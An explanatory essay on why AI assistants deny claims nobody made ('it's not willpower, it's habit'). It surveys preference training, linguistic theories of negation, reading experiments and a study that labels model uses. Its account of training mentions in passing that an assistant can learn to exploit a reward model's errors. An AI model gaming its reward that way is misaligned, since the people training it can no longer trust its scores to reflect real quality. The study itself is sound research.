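# Why AI assistants rebut positions their users never held

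## The habit and how assistants are trained on preferences

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude often deny a claim before making their own, even when nobody in the conversation has made the claim they deny. Suppose a user asks, "How do I start running in the mornings?" and the assistant replies, "Morning running isn't about willpower, it's about habit. Put your shoes by the bed tonight." The advice about the shoes answers the question, but the assistant first rebuts the idea that morning running is about willpower, which the user never suggested.

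Now suppose the user had written, "I can't get myself to run in the mornings, I have no willpower. How do I start?" The first sentence of the same reply would be useful here, because the user has blamed willpower and the reply offers a different explanation. The wording is identical in both cases, so a reader can't tell them apart by searching for the phrase and has to look at what came before it.

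The first sentence of the reply is a corrective negation, a construction that denies one alternative (X) and asserts another (Y) in its place. Here X is willpower and Y is habit. *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026), an October study of the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models, illustrates the role of context with a slow computer and the sentence "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O". If the user has reported that a faster processor didn't help, the context gives some reason to consider the processor, which makes it a live alternative and licenses the denial. The user need not have blamed the processor, since trying a new one was enough to bring the idea in. If nothing has raised the processor, the denial is unlicensed. Peng and colleagues also class a denial as redundant when the answer has already ruled the processor out.

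### The family of forms

The same habit takes several grammatical shapes. Each example below could open an answer to the plain question about running.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Replacement | "Morning running is not a matter of willpower but of habit." |
| Addition | "Morning running is not just exercise but a way to structure your day." |
| Trailing denial | "Morning running is a matter of habit, not willpower." |
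| "Y rather than X" | "Treat it as a habit rather than a test of willpower." |
| Reassurance by denial | "You're not lazy." |
| Announced misconception | "Most people think morning running takes willpower." |

People used these forms long before chatbots. Oremus (2026), in *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, finds three in *Julius Caesar*, including "I come to bury Caesar, not to praise him." The construction had no agreed popular name until chatbots made it noticeable. "Negative parallelism" is the most popular name Oremus has seen, while a product manager at OpenAI calls it "contrastive phrasing".

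Silvennoinen, in *Not only apples but also oranges*, studied the forms in about 3.3 million words of British newspapers and conversation. The examples include an editorial's complaint that politicians have started to "talk not about the world but about the planet" and a sports page's line that "this is showbiz now, not a sport". The linguist James McCawley, whose list Silvennoinen reproduces, treated such variants as forms of a single construction: "John drank not coffee but tea"; "John drank tea, not coffee"; "John didn't drink coffee, he drank tea". The last, which puts two full clauses side by side, is closest to the chatbot's "it's not X, it's Y". In all of them, a writer can delete the mention of coffee and still report that John drank tea, so anything the denial contributes is to the conversation.

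Addition, as in "not only apples but also oranges", is slightly different because the speaker keeps the apples and rejects only the idea that there was nothing else. OpenAI's announcement *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) shows answers from an older and a newer version of ChatGPT side by side. In one example, a user asked about the biggest baseball signing of the winter and why it mattered for the sport's longer-term outlook. The older version concluded, "It's not just a signing — it's a signal", although the user had already taken it to be more than a signing.

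"Rather than" is the quietest member of the family and easy to read past. Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, an October study of English research papers in natural language processing, compare its use in 2019, in 2026 and in papers that language models wrote. They group it with "instead of" and "as opposed to" as substitution, and set these apart from plain negation ("not X but Y") and from emphatic forms such as "not only X but Y". (For "rather than" they use the letters the other way round, with Y for the rejected alternative.)

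Reassurance by denial often has no Y, and its X describes the user. The same OpenAI announcement shows a user asking why they can't find love in San Francisco. The older version began, "First of all — you're not broken, and it's not just you." OpenAI criticized that opening as unnecessary and unhelpful, and conceded that the older version's tone could come across as "making unwarranted assumptions about user intent or emotions". The newer answer, which OpenAI presents as an improvement, still opens with a denial, but about people in general, saying that their trouble with dating there is "not usually because there's something wrong with them". The older version also told a user who had forgotten their reusable grocery bags, "You're not a terrible person," according to TechRadar's *These 5 prompts really showed how ChatGPT 5.3 still has plenty of 'cringe'*.

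The last form doesn't need a negation. Phrases like "Most people think" and "the common mistake is" present what follows as a correction. The newer answer about dating does the same with "This sounds counterintuitive, but it's common", which implies that the user expected the opposite. The broader term "corrective framing" covers both these openings and the negations.

*Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) classifies formulaic contrasts as rhetorical templates and generic reassurance as canned empathy. The test for a contrast is whether, in context, it advances the argument or only adds emphasis. The test for reassurance is whether it addresses the particulars of what the person said. Models use several of these forms more often than human writers do, but a count alone does not separate useful denials from unnecessary ones.

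### How preference training works

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing. This makes it good at imitating documents but unreliable as an assistant. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and on judgments about which answers are better. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Current training methods differ in many details, but the basic parts are easiest to see in InstructGPT's.

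OpenAI first hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to prompts. It then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using about 13,000 prompts. This step is called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The model can pick up any habit in the examples before anyone compares two answers.

Next, the model produced four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and a contractor ranked each set from best to worst. Ranking four answers yields six pairs and ranking nine yields 36, each with a better and a worse answer. A collection of such pairs is called preference data. The raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so another careful person would have made the opposite choice in a good share of cases.

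OpenAI then trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. To turn two such numbers into a prediction, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write in a form equivalent to this one:

$$P(a \text{ beats } b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

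Here $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the rewards of answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Adding 10 to both rewards doesn't change the probability, because only the difference matters. A score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of another answer to the same prompt. During training, the developers adjust the reward model so that it gives high probability to the choices the raters made.

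In the final step, optimization, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model only approximates the raters' judgments, and an assistant can learn to exploit its errors, so Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from the score when the assistant drifted too far from its supervised fine-tuned version. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

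This step can greatly enlarge a small preference. Rafailov and colleagues give a formula for the ideal outcome of the optimization, which implies that a lead of $d$ in reward multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e^{d/\beta}$. Suppose, as an invented example, that only two answers are possible, one with an unprompted denial and one without, and that raters pick the one with the denial 55 times in 100. That corresponds to a lead of 0.2. If β is 0.1, the odds of the denial rise by a factor of about 7.4, so an assistant that had used it in 10% of its answers would end up using it in about 45%. Real training only approximates the ideal, and the example isn't evidence that raters do prefer the denial. It does show that a preference too slight for any single rater to notice could have a large effect.

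Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the assistant directly on the preference pairs. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that this removes the need for an explicit reward model. DPO replaces each reward in the formula above with β times a measure of how much more likely the assistant is now to give that answer than its starting version was.

Oremus quotes Tuhin Chakrabarty, a computer scientist who studies AI writing, as saying that some laboratories use AI in place of human raters or alongside them. An LLM judge is a language model that compares two answers, usually using written criteria, and picks the better one. Its choice can depend on which answer it reads first, so Peng and colleagues gave their judges each pair in both orders. Among the public datasets that Zamaraeva and colleagues examine, GPT-4 rated the 61,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and GPT-4o rated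 the 270,000 pairs in the Tülu 3 mixture. People rated the much smaller HelpSteer2 (7,000 pairs) and HelpSteer3 (22,000 pairs).

The rater is seldom the person who asked the question. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had to infer what a user meant from the prompt alone. That limitation matters more for this habit than for an error like a wrong date. A rater who reads "You're not broken" sees a kind sentence addressed to somebody else, and may never ask whether that person had felt broken. Their raters also filled in a checklist for each answer, which covered invented facts, harmful advice and moral judgment, among other things, but not views that the answer attributed to the user.

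### The two disputes

People who object to an unprompted denial often say the assistant has put words in their mouth, but whether it has is disputed. On one view, "it's not about willpower" implies that the user thought it was, and "you're not broken" implies that they feared they were. OpenAI's phrase about unwarranted assumptions is closer to this view. On the other view, a denial can address a common idea rather than the user's own. Plenty of people do blame willpower when they fail to get up early, and an adviser can dismiss that idea without having any opinion about what this user believes, in which case the denial is at worst unnecessary. Peng and colleagues check first whether a correction misattributes a position to someone, and only later whether anything in the context called for it.

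The second dispute is about where the habit comes from. Zamaraeva and colleagues conjecture that it is a side effect of training on pairwise preferences. On their account, raters slightly favor the contrast because it seems careful or honest in a single answer, and because they see one answer at a time, they don't notice how repetitive it becomes. Chakrabarty, in Oremus's article, finds it plausible that human reviewers gave such sentences high marks because they look like insight. But Oremus also reports an explanation that doesn't depend on raters liking the contrast. A model writes one piece of text at a time, and after "This is", it may be easier to continue with "not just" and the obvious description than to go straight to an apt one. Such sentences were also in the human writing that models first learned from, and models could have picked them up again from the example answers used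 in training. If preferences are responsible, raters and reward models should favor an answer with the denial over the same answer without it, and the habit should grow when a developer trains on their choices.

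## What a denial takes for granted

Whether "it's not about willpower" attributes to the user a claim they never made depends on what a speaker takes for granted when denying something. Linguists in pragmatics, the study of how context contributes to meaning, were debating this by the 1970s. They broadly agree that a denial needs some support from its context, but disagree about what kind. On the strong view, denying X signals that someone believes X or might believe it. On the weak view, X only has to be accessible as an alternative, even if nobody believes it.

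### The strong view

In *Negation in language*, Givón (2018) imagines two answers to the question "What's new?" The listener responds to "My wife is pregnant" with congratulations, but to "My wife isn't pregnant" with "Gee, was she supposed to be?" Even if the second answer is true, it is odd because nothing had given the listener a reason to think about a pregnancy.

Givón explains the oddity with a condition on denials. A speaker who denies X assumes that the listener has heard X, believes it, would probably take it for granted or at least knows of the idea. Two pages later, he states the condition much more strongly. In an affirmative statement the speaker knows something that the listener doesn't, but in a denial, "The hearer knows wrong, the speaker knows better." The two versions differ considerably, since people know of many ideas they don't believe. The pregnancy example supports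 only the milder one. If the listener knew that the couple had been trying for a baby, "My wife isn't pregnant" would be ordinary news, even if the listener had no opinion about whether they had succeeded.

A general expectation can also make a denial natural. Givón points out that a story can begin "There was once a man who didn't have a head" but hardly "There was once a man who didn't look like a frog." Nobody held any view about this particular man before the story began, but the first opening works because people normally have heads. By the same reasoning, a widespread assumption that early rising takes willpower could make it natural to deny this to someone who has never mentioned it.

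Givón also counted clauses in a few English texts. Negative clauses made up 5% of an academic text and 12% of a novel, a difference Givón attributes to disagreements between characters in fiction. Writers rarely used a denial to introduce something new. In affirmative clauses from four texts, 44% of direct objects were indefinite ("a horse"), the usual form for a first mention. In negative clauses from two novels, all 75 of the objects that referred to a particular thing were definite ("the horse"). These samples are small, but they suggest that when writers deny something, they refer to things the reader already knows about. Both views predict this, because a novelist can introduce a horse without making anyone believe anything about it.

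The French linguist Ducrot takes the strong view in *Slovenian Lectures*. On his account, a negative sentence presents two points of view. "John won't come" presents both the view that John will come and a rejection of that view. The speaker normally sides with the rejection, but both are part of what the sentence means.

Ducrot uses the two voices to explain an unpleasant move in domestic arguments. A woman asks her husband to take the rubbish down, and he answers, "I can't do everything." This is a weak argument, since she asked him to do only one thing. Ducrot proposes that the husband casts his wife as the voice that says he *can* do everything, which is absurd, and then presents himself as reasonable for rejecting it. Many complaints about chatbots describe something similar, in which the assistant appears wise by rejecting a position that it supplied itself.

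Ducrot's theory puts a second voice into every denial but leaves open whose voice it is, so it need not be the listener's. In another of Ducrot's examples, someone hears "John won't come" and protests, "But I never said John would come!" The speaker can answer, "I wasn't thinking of you, I was thinking of somebody else." Ducrot treats both replies as legitimate readings of the original sentence and adds that many ways of using language depend on this ambiguity. The same exchange takes place when a user objects, "I never said it was about willpower," and someone defending the assistant replies that it meant people in general.

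### The weak view

The weak view starts from focus, the part of a sentence that a speaker singles out, usually by stressing it. In "John drank TEA", the focus is on tea. Rooth (1992), in *A Theory of Focus Interpretation*, proposed that such a sentence has a second value alongside its ordinary meaning. This is a set of alternatives, which a listener obtains by putting other things in place of the focus:

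$$\{\text{John drank } x : x \text{ is something John might have drunk}\}$$

The set of alternatives contains "John drank tea", "John drank coffee" and so on, and context narrows it. The set is used to fit the sentence to its context. Rooth (2007) illustrates that changing which element a question asks about moves the focus of the answer to match. The answer to "What did John drink?" has stress on "tea", and the answer to "Who drank tea?" has stress on "John". "John drank coffee" belongs to the set because it is a possible answer to the first question, whether or not anyone thinks it is true.

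Linguists disagree about where the alternatives come from. *How are Alternatives Computed?* argues that they come from what a sentence presupposes in its context, and that focus contributes only by triggering presuppositions. Goodhue (2021) distinguishes alternatives that the context supports from those that people construct on the spot. A reader who meets an unprompted denial such as "it's not about willpower" can still make sense of it by constructing the contrast, so understanding the denial doesn't prove that the context called for it.

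The most direct evidence for the weak view comes from the word "but". Toosarvandani (2014), in *Contrast and the structure of discourse*, examines its corrective use, as in "Liz doesn't dance, but sing." Anscombre and Ducrot had proposed in 1977 that this use requires an earlier assertion for the speaker to reject, but they noticed exceptions themselves. Asked whether Peter is French, someone can answer, "No, he isn't French, but Belgian," even though the question asserted nothing. A speaker can also answer a promise to try with "I'm not asking you to try but to succeed", although a promise isn't a claim anyone could contradict.

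Toosarvandani (2013), in *Corrective but coordinates clauses not always but sometimes*, credits another example to David Beaver. One person declares that they are absolutely certain Peter is not French, and the other replies, "No, you're right, he's not French, but Belgian." The reply is natural even though the listener has just said that Peter is not French and the speaker has agreed. This is a serious problem for the claim that a denial signals a listener who "knows wrong", and it leads Toosarvandani to call the label "corrective" a misnomer.

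On Toosarvandani's account, a sentence like "Max eats not chard but spinach" depends on a question rather than an earlier assertion. Both halves must help answer the same negative question, which may be unspoken. Here the question is what Max doesn't eat, and the first half gives chard as an answer while the second rules out spinach. The context therefore has to make that question available, but nobody in it needs to have a mistaken belief about Max's diet.

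Similarly, Peng and colleagues report that Shao and Wang (2010) identified a "pseudo-denial" use of the Mandarin "not X, but Y", in which the negation doesn't retract any claim held in the context. The writer rejects X to make Y stand out. Giora (2006), drawing on conversations and written texts, goes further and doubts that negation differs fundamentally from affirmation. If it doesn't, there is less reason to think that denials must meet a special condition.

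Still, the weak view doesn't justify every denial. Silvennoinen gives the example of a green T-shirt, which is not yellow, red, black or white. Someone who says "My T-shirt is not yellow" needs strong support from the context, because otherwise there is no reason to mention yellow rather than any other color the shirt isn't. Adding "it's green" makes the contrast easier to follow but doesn't explain why the speaker chose yellow.

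### Presupposition, appropriate use and inference

Much of the disagreement about misattribution comes from using "presuppose" for three different things: a logical property of a sentence, a condition on using the sentence appropriately, and a conclusion a listener draws about the speaker.

"You've stopped relying on willpower" and "You haven't stopped relying on willpower" both take for granted that you once relied on it. This logical property is called semantic presupposition. Under the classical definition, given by Zhang and Xu (2023) in *论焦点预设* ("On focus presupposition"), sentence A presupposes sentence B if B is true both when A is true and when A is false. Seuren (1988), in *Presupposition and negation*, traces the idea that negation preserves presuppositions to the philosopher P. F. Strawson's work in the early 1950s.

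The sentence "Morning running isn't about willpower" does not presuppose that somebody believes it is. In a country where everyone has always correctly attributed early running to habit, the sentence would be true even though nobody believed that running was about willpower.

Two other standard tests give the same result. First, a presupposition usually survives when a speaker puts the sentence after "if". "If you've stopped relying on willpower, you can sell the motivational posters" still implies that you once relied on it, but "If morning running isn't about willpower, a better alarm clock might be enough" doesn't imply that anyone thinks it is. Second, a speaker normally can't take back a presupposition without self-contradiction. "You've stopped relying on willpower, and you never relied on it" is contradictory, but "Morning running isn't about willpower, and nobody ever thought it was"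 is strange but consistent.

Givón also rejects the idea that a denial logically presupposes the claim it denies, because a speaker who denied X while presupposing X would contradict themselves. That argument rules out only the presupposition that X is true, so the imaginary country is still needed to rule out the presupposition that somebody *believes* X.

A contrast does presuppose something else. "It's not the goat that John killed" takes for granted that John killed something, as Givón notes, and Zhang and Xu argue more generally that marking part of a sentence as the focus presupposes that some value for that part makes the sentence true. Similarly, "it's not about willpower, it's about habit" takes for granted that morning running is about something. A user might object that it depends on sleep, daylight and many other things, but that objection would concern the assistant's view of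 running rather than whether it misread the user.

A denial can be true and still inappropriate, as when "My wife isn't pregnant" baffles the listener. Linguists often look for conditions on appropriate use by asking whether the listener could protest with "Hey, wait a minute". Someone who hears the denial about running could naturally say, "Hey, wait a minute, I didn't know anyone thought it was about willpower," or "Hey, wait a minute, who brought up willpower?" The test shows that the denial required something that the context lacked, but not whether that was someone who held the view or just an earlier mention of it.

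That leaves the listener's inference that the speaker thinks they hold the denied belief. A speaker can cancel this inference by saying, "It's not about willpower, and I know you don't think it is." The sentence isn't contradictory, and a listener who takes it at face value no longer has reason to feel misjudged. So when users say that an assistant attributed a belief to them, their claim is most defensible if it is about this inference, and how far it holds depends on what a reasonable reader would infer.

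### How a listener gets from a denial to a belief

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker's account of conversation shows how the inference works. *Common Ground* (2002) defines the common ground as what all participants accept for the purposes of the conversation, provided that they all believe that everyone accepts it, all believe that everyone believes this, and so on. Acceptance is weaker than belief. For example, two people can plan a trip on the assumption that the train will be on time even if both privately doubt it.

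In earlier work, Stalnaker described an assertion as a way of narrowing down the possibilities that the common ground leaves open. If $C$ is the set of open possibilities and $X$ the set in which X is true, a successful denial of X leaves:

$$C' = C \setminus X$$

When a speaker denies X, the participants discard every possibility in which X holds. This narrows the possibilities only if X was still open, which it can be even if everyone thinks it unlikely. Beaver's example shows that a contrast can be informative even when X has been ruled out. Both speakers already knew the answer wasn't France, and "Belgian" supplied the new information.

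But a claim needs to be more than open to be worth denying, since the common ground also leaves open whether morning running is about owning a dog. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people interpret one another on the assumption that speakers are cooperating, and set out maxims that cooperative speakers follow. Under the maxim of relation, speakers should be relevant, and under the maxim of quantity, they should give as much information as the exchange requires and no more. Denying that morning running is about owning a dog would breach both maxims.

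Many linguists judge relevance by the question under discussion, a notion that Craige Roberts developed. At any point in a conversation, the speakers are trying to answer some question, stated or implied, and a contribution is relevant if it helps to answer it. A user who asks "How do I start running in the mornings?" wants a method, and "Put your shoes by the bed" is one. "It's not about willpower, it's about habit" instead answers the question of what early running depends on. The user didn't ask that, so they have to work out why the assistant is answering it.

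People constantly make such repairs without noticing. If a colleague says, "I can't stay, I have to pick up my sister," listeners who didn't know about the sister simply add her to the common ground and carry on. The philosopher David Lewis called this accommodation. His rule, in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game* (1979), is that if what someone says needs a presupposition to be acceptable, and that presupposition is missing, it comes into existence at that point, other things being equal and within certain limits.

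Lewis's rule concerns presuppositions, but a listener can treat the condition on denials in much the same way. A user who trusts the assistant to be cooperative might reason as follows:

1. The assistant told me that running isn't about willpower.
2. That would be worth saying only if willpower were a live alternative.
3. Nobody else is in this conversation, and I am the one asking for help.
4. So the assistant probably thinks that I blame my willpower.

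The first two steps require only the weak view, and accommodation could stop there, with the user accepting that willpower is an idea worth considering. The fourth step goes beyond the weak view. The user might equally conclude that the assistant had a common belief in mind or, after seeing a hundred such sentences, that it writes this way regardless of what anyone thinks. Readers can therefore take the same sentence as an accusation or as padding.

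The wording of X makes some of these conclusions easier to reach than others. Many strangers have opinions about willpower and running, so a denial can plausibly be aimed at them. Hardly anyone has an opinion about whether this particular user is lazy, so when the assistant says "You're not lazy," the people most likely to hold that view are the user and the assistant. The charge of misattribution is therefore most plausible when the denial is meant to reassure, even though "You're not lazy" doesn't presuppose that anyone holds the view any more than the sentence about willpower does.

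### Objecting to someone's words

Some denials depend more heavily on an earlier speaker. The linguist Laurence Horn distinguished descriptive negation, which rejects what a sentence claims about the world, from metalinguistic negation, which rejects the way someone put it. Toosarvandani quotes Horn's gloss of metalinguistic negation as "I object to U", where U is an utterance. The objection may be to the utterance's pronunciation, its tone, or something it suggests without stating.

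Silvennoinen, in *Constructional schemas in variation*, reproduces a finer classification by Bart Geurts. Its metalinguistic examples include:

- rejecting a presupposition: "Barney didn't take his wife to Acapulco—he isn't even married—but his girlfriend";
- rejecting an implicature, meaning something that a speaker suggests without stating: "He didn't have six beers: he had at least seven";
- rejecting a form, as when someone repeats the word "tomato" in order to correct its pronunciation.

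The second example rejects the suggestion that he stopped at six beers. It doesn't deny that he drank six, since anyone who drank seven also drank six. Silvennoinen notes that speakers often use the "not only" form in similar situations. ChatGPT's "It's not just a signing — it's a signal" has this structure. It would suit a conversation in which somebody had implied that the deal was only a signing, but the user in OpenAI's example hadn't implied that.

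According to a passage that Rogers quotes, Horn held that metalinguistic negation occurs naturally only when speakers respond to someone else's earlier utterance or correct themselves. Something close to the strong view is right for these denials, although the earlier speaker need not have believed what they said. Suppose an assistant tells someone who missed a week of running, "That's not a failure, it's data." If the sentence objects to the word "failure", someone should already have used it. If nobody did, the assistant has almost literally put a word in the user's mouth, and anyone can check this by searching the conversation.

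Silvennoinen and Toosarvandani both follow James McCawley in saying that only some contrasts of this kind are metalinguistic. Someone who says "He isn't French, but Belgian" is denying that the man is French, not objecting to the word "French".

### Experiments on context

Readers generally take longer over negative sentences than affirmative ones. *Negatives and Meaning* (Roitman, 2023) links this to the fact that a denial brings its positive counterpart to mind, to a degree that depends on the context. Several experiments have found that negative sentences are easier to process when the context supports the denial, as we would expect if denials need such support.

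Peter Wason ran the earliest experiment on what denials take for granted, reported in *The Contexts of Plausible Denial* (1965). Participants looked at eight numbered circles, seven of one color and one of another, and then completed sentences about individual circles. Suppose seven were red and number 4 was blue. People were quicker to complete a true denial that the odd circle had the usual color ("Circle 4 is not red") than a true denial that an ordinary circle had the unusual color ("Circle 3 is not blue"). Wason proposed that denials are most plausible when they correct an expectation, and seven red circles create an expectation of red.

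This result counts against the blunt version of the strong view. The participants had just seen the circles, so the expectation helped even though probably nobody present thought that number 4 was red. But the milder version requires only that a participant could imagine somebody who would guess red, which was easy to do.

In *When the Truth Is Not Too Hard to Handle*, Nieuwland and Kuperberg (2008) measured electrical activity in the brain while people read. They looked at the N400, a response that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is harder to fit with its context. In affirmative sentences, a word that made the sentence false produced a larger N400 than one that made it true. They tested whether "not" would disrupt this pattern.

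Whether readers took account of the negation straight away depended on whether the denial was a natural thing to say. In sentences like "In moderation, drinking red wine isn't bad/good", they did, since the false word ("good") again produced the larger response. In sentences like "A baby bunny's fur isn't very hard/soft", true and false words produced similar responses. The experiment gives good evidence that an appropriate denial is easy to process and an inappropriate one isn't. It can't show whether a denial is appropriate because some people hold the belief being denied or because the idea comes readily to mind, since red wine differs from bunny fur in both respects. Some people believe that wine is bad for you, and their belief also makes the idea come readily to mind.

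*Why We Simulate Negated Information* (Tian, Breheny and Ferguson, 2010) examines how readers process a denial that has no context. Participants read a sentence, saw a picture and judged whether the sentence had mentioned the pictured object. After "Jane didn't cook the spaghetti", they responded faster to a picture of cooked spaghetti, the state the sentence denies. After "It was Jane who didn't cook the spaghetti", they responded faster to uncooked spaghetti, the state that matches the sentence.

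Both sentences contain the same denial, so negation alone can't explain why the cooked spaghetti came to mind in only one case. Tian and colleagues attribute the difference to the question under discussion. The plain denial leads readers to accommodate the question of whether Jane cooked the spaghetti, which makes the cooked version relevant. The other sentence takes for granted that someone didn't cook it and addresses who that was. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to observing accommodation, and readers seem to supply a question. That fits the weak view well, but the researchers didn't ask readers whether anyone in the story thought that Jane had cooked.

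Nordmeyer and Frank (2014), in *A Pragmatic Account of the Processing of Negative Sentences*, varied the strength of the expectation by degrees. Participants saw a group of characters, some of whom had a certain item, such as apples, and then judged a sentence about one more character, such as "Bob has no apples". They were slowest to accept a true denial when none of the others had apples, and accepting it became easier as more of the others had them. Other participants described the same kinds of scenes. The less likely they were to use a negative description in a given context, the longer the first group took to process one. As with Wason's circles, participants could see that Bob had nothing, and the denial became easier even though no one in view wrongly believed that he had apples.

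All four experiments support the claim that denials need context. Those by Wason and by Nordmeyer and Frank count against the view that a denial needs an actual believer, but none of the four rules out the view that it needs a possible one. To separate the views, an experimenter would have to mention X every time and vary only whether the listener accepts it. One participant might write "I think it's willpower", and another "My brother says it's willpower, but I don't buy it." If the same denial were equally easy to read after both, accessibility would be enough. The experimenter could then ask each reader what the speaker thinks they believe. That is the question that matters for misattribution, and it can't be answered from reading times.

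### One sentence in three contexts

Take the sentence "Your basil isn't thirsty, it's short of light," and suppose it is true each time an assistant writes it.

In one conversation the user has written, "My basil keeps flopping over. I can't be watering it enough." If the assistant replies that underwatering isn't the cause, the denial satisfies the strong view, because the user believes the claim being denied. It also satisfies the weak view, because the user has just raised underwatering as a possibility. The user will correctly infer that the assistant thinks they blame underwatering. The denial is also useful, since it may stop them from overwatering the plant.

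Another user writes only, "My basil keeps flopping over. What's wrong with it?" The user doesn't mention water, but thirst is an obvious guess about a drooping plant, so X (that the basil needs water) is likely. The blunt version of the strong view still requires a user who "knows wrong", and this one may have no theory at all. The milder version is satisfied because the user might well hold X. On the weak view, the symptom makes thirst a live alternative. If the user protests that they never blamed the watering, the assistant can fairly reply that many people would. Peng and colleagues take this approach in their decision tree, where a concrete cue in the context can license a denial even if nobody has endorsed X.

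A third user writes, "My basil has grown long, pale stems that lean toward the window. Why?" These symptoms point to a lack of light, and nothing suggests thirst, so neither view justifies denying that the plant is thirsty. On the strong view, the denial signals a mistaken belief that the assistant had no reason to expect. On the weak view, it raises an irrelevant possibility, and the user feels misjudged because they try to work out why the assistant mentioned it. The reply "Your basil is short of light" would have answered the question without giving the user anything to explain.

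## How often assistants deny something nobody raised

To count unprompted denials, researchers must distinguish denials the context supports from those it doesn't, and both from sentences that openly attribute a view to someone. Peng and colleagues built a test to do this for the Mandarin construction "not X, but Y" and applied it to 307 uses by five commercial models.

### Six checks

Annotators read the prompt and the complete answer. They work out what X and Y are, who, if anyone, is committed to X, and which question is still open at that point. They then go through six checks in a fixed order, citing evidence for each, and stop at the first one the sentence fails.

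The earlier sentence about the slow computer, "the bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O", means that the computer keeps waiting for its disk while the processor has spare capacity. The first three checks concern outright defects.

1. Does the sentence conflict with the facts, contradict itself or wrongly exclude something? It would if the user had posted a log with the processor at full load and the disk idle.
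2. Does it misattribute a position? It would if the assistant wrote "not the CPU, as you believe, but disk I/O" to someone who had said only that their computer was slow.
3. Does it reject X inappropriately or disrupt the reader's interpretation? Annotators need a specific consequence here, such as an answer that replaces the user's question with another one. A missing reason to mention the CPU doesn't count, because check 5 covers that.

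Any of these faults makes the use defective. The other three checks concern what the correction does for the answer.

4. Do X and Y form a real contrast? "Not the CPU, but Tuesday" doesn't.
5. Does the context contain a concrete cue for ruling out X? The user's report that a faster processor didn't help is such a cue. It has to exist independently of the contrast, since otherwise every denial would license itself by mentioning the thing it denies.
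6. Does the correction make progress on the open question? It does if it settles a point that was still open, supplies a missing replacement or repairs something that somebody has committed to. Repeating a correction that the answer has already completed doesn't help.

A use that passes all six checks is substantive. One that fails check 4, 5 or 6 is optional, meaning correct but unneeded. It is unlicensed if it fails check 5 and redundant if it fails check 6.

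Check 5 mostly decides how to classify two sports texts that the researchers compare. In the first, a model wrote a victory speech for a swimmer who had long struggled with injury. The swimmer recalls "not the moment I touched the wall", but every morning of the past few years. A new champion would naturally recall the finish, and the years of injury give the swimmer a reason to set it aside, so this use is substantive. In the second text, a commentary on Lionel Messi's World Cup title, the model wrote that Messi triumphed "not because he finally won" but because he had given more than twenty years for this redemption. Nothing in the prompt or the answer had reduced the title to winning, so the use is unlicensed. The denial is also odd because winning the title consists of winning the final.

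The Messi example is open to argument, since a football fan could say the commentary was answering the many people who described the 2022 World Cup as the one Messi finally won. But Check 5 requires a cue in the context, and a common opinion outside the conversation isn't one.

The requested speech is for an imagined crowd and the requested commentary is for imagined readers, so neither text's denial concerns the person who typed the prompt. The swimmer's sentence passes all six checks even though nobody has claimed the swimmer was thinking about the wall.

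### The results

Peng and colleagues selected 308 uses of the construction from the models' answers to 1,061 Chinese prompts from four public benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled the uses but refused one that dealt with cybersecurity. The comparison column covers 33 uses by human writers, taken from online answers, exam solutions, student essays and role-played dialogue.

| Label | Models | Human writers |
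|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 141 (45.9%) | 21 (63.6%) |
| Unlicensed | 74 (24.1%) | 4 (12.1%) |
| Redundant | 86 (28.0%) | 7 (21.2%) |
| No real contrast | 2 (0.7%) | 0 |
| Defective | 4 (1.3%) | 1 (3.0%) |
| Total | 307 | 33 |

Of the four defective uses by models, two conflicted with the facts and two misattributed a position. Annotators stop at the first fault, so the two that conflicted with the facts could also have misattributed a position, but that would bring the total number of misattributions to only four in 307.

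The unlicensed uses are far more common, at about a quarter of the sample. Between 12% and 34% of answers contained the construction, depending on the model. If a quarter of those uses are unlicensed, roughly 3 to 8 answers in every 100 would include one. The estimate is rough because Peng and colleagues didn't design the sample to measure proportions in model writing generally, and they warn against reading it that way. The estimate also leaves out every other form of the habit.

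Redundant uses tend to come late, at a median of 86% of the way through the answer, and about a third follow a summarizing phrase. Typically, the model has already explained that the processor is fine, then denies again while wrapping up that it is a problem. The median position is 54% for unlicensed uses and 34% for substantive ones. An unprompted denial in the opening sentence, like the one about morning running, is therefore not typical in this sample.

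The data suggest, but can't establish, that people write fewer unlicensed denials per use of the construction than models do. Four of the 33 human uses were unlicensed, half the models' share of 24%. If the 33 were a random sample, however, four would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about 5% to 27%, which includes the models' share. The people were also responding to different prompts, and a different labeler, OpenAI's Codex, classified their uses. Those labels didn't go through the review that the labels for the models' uses received.

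### How far to trust the labels

Claude labeled the models' uses, and people then audited the labels. Separately, two annotators with a background in linguistics labeled the same 100 cases without conferring. They agreed on the main category (substantive, optional or defective) in 77 cases and on the exact label in 66. These figures don't measure how often either annotator would have agreed with Claude.

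Two people who guessed would also agree some of the time. Cohen's κ corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

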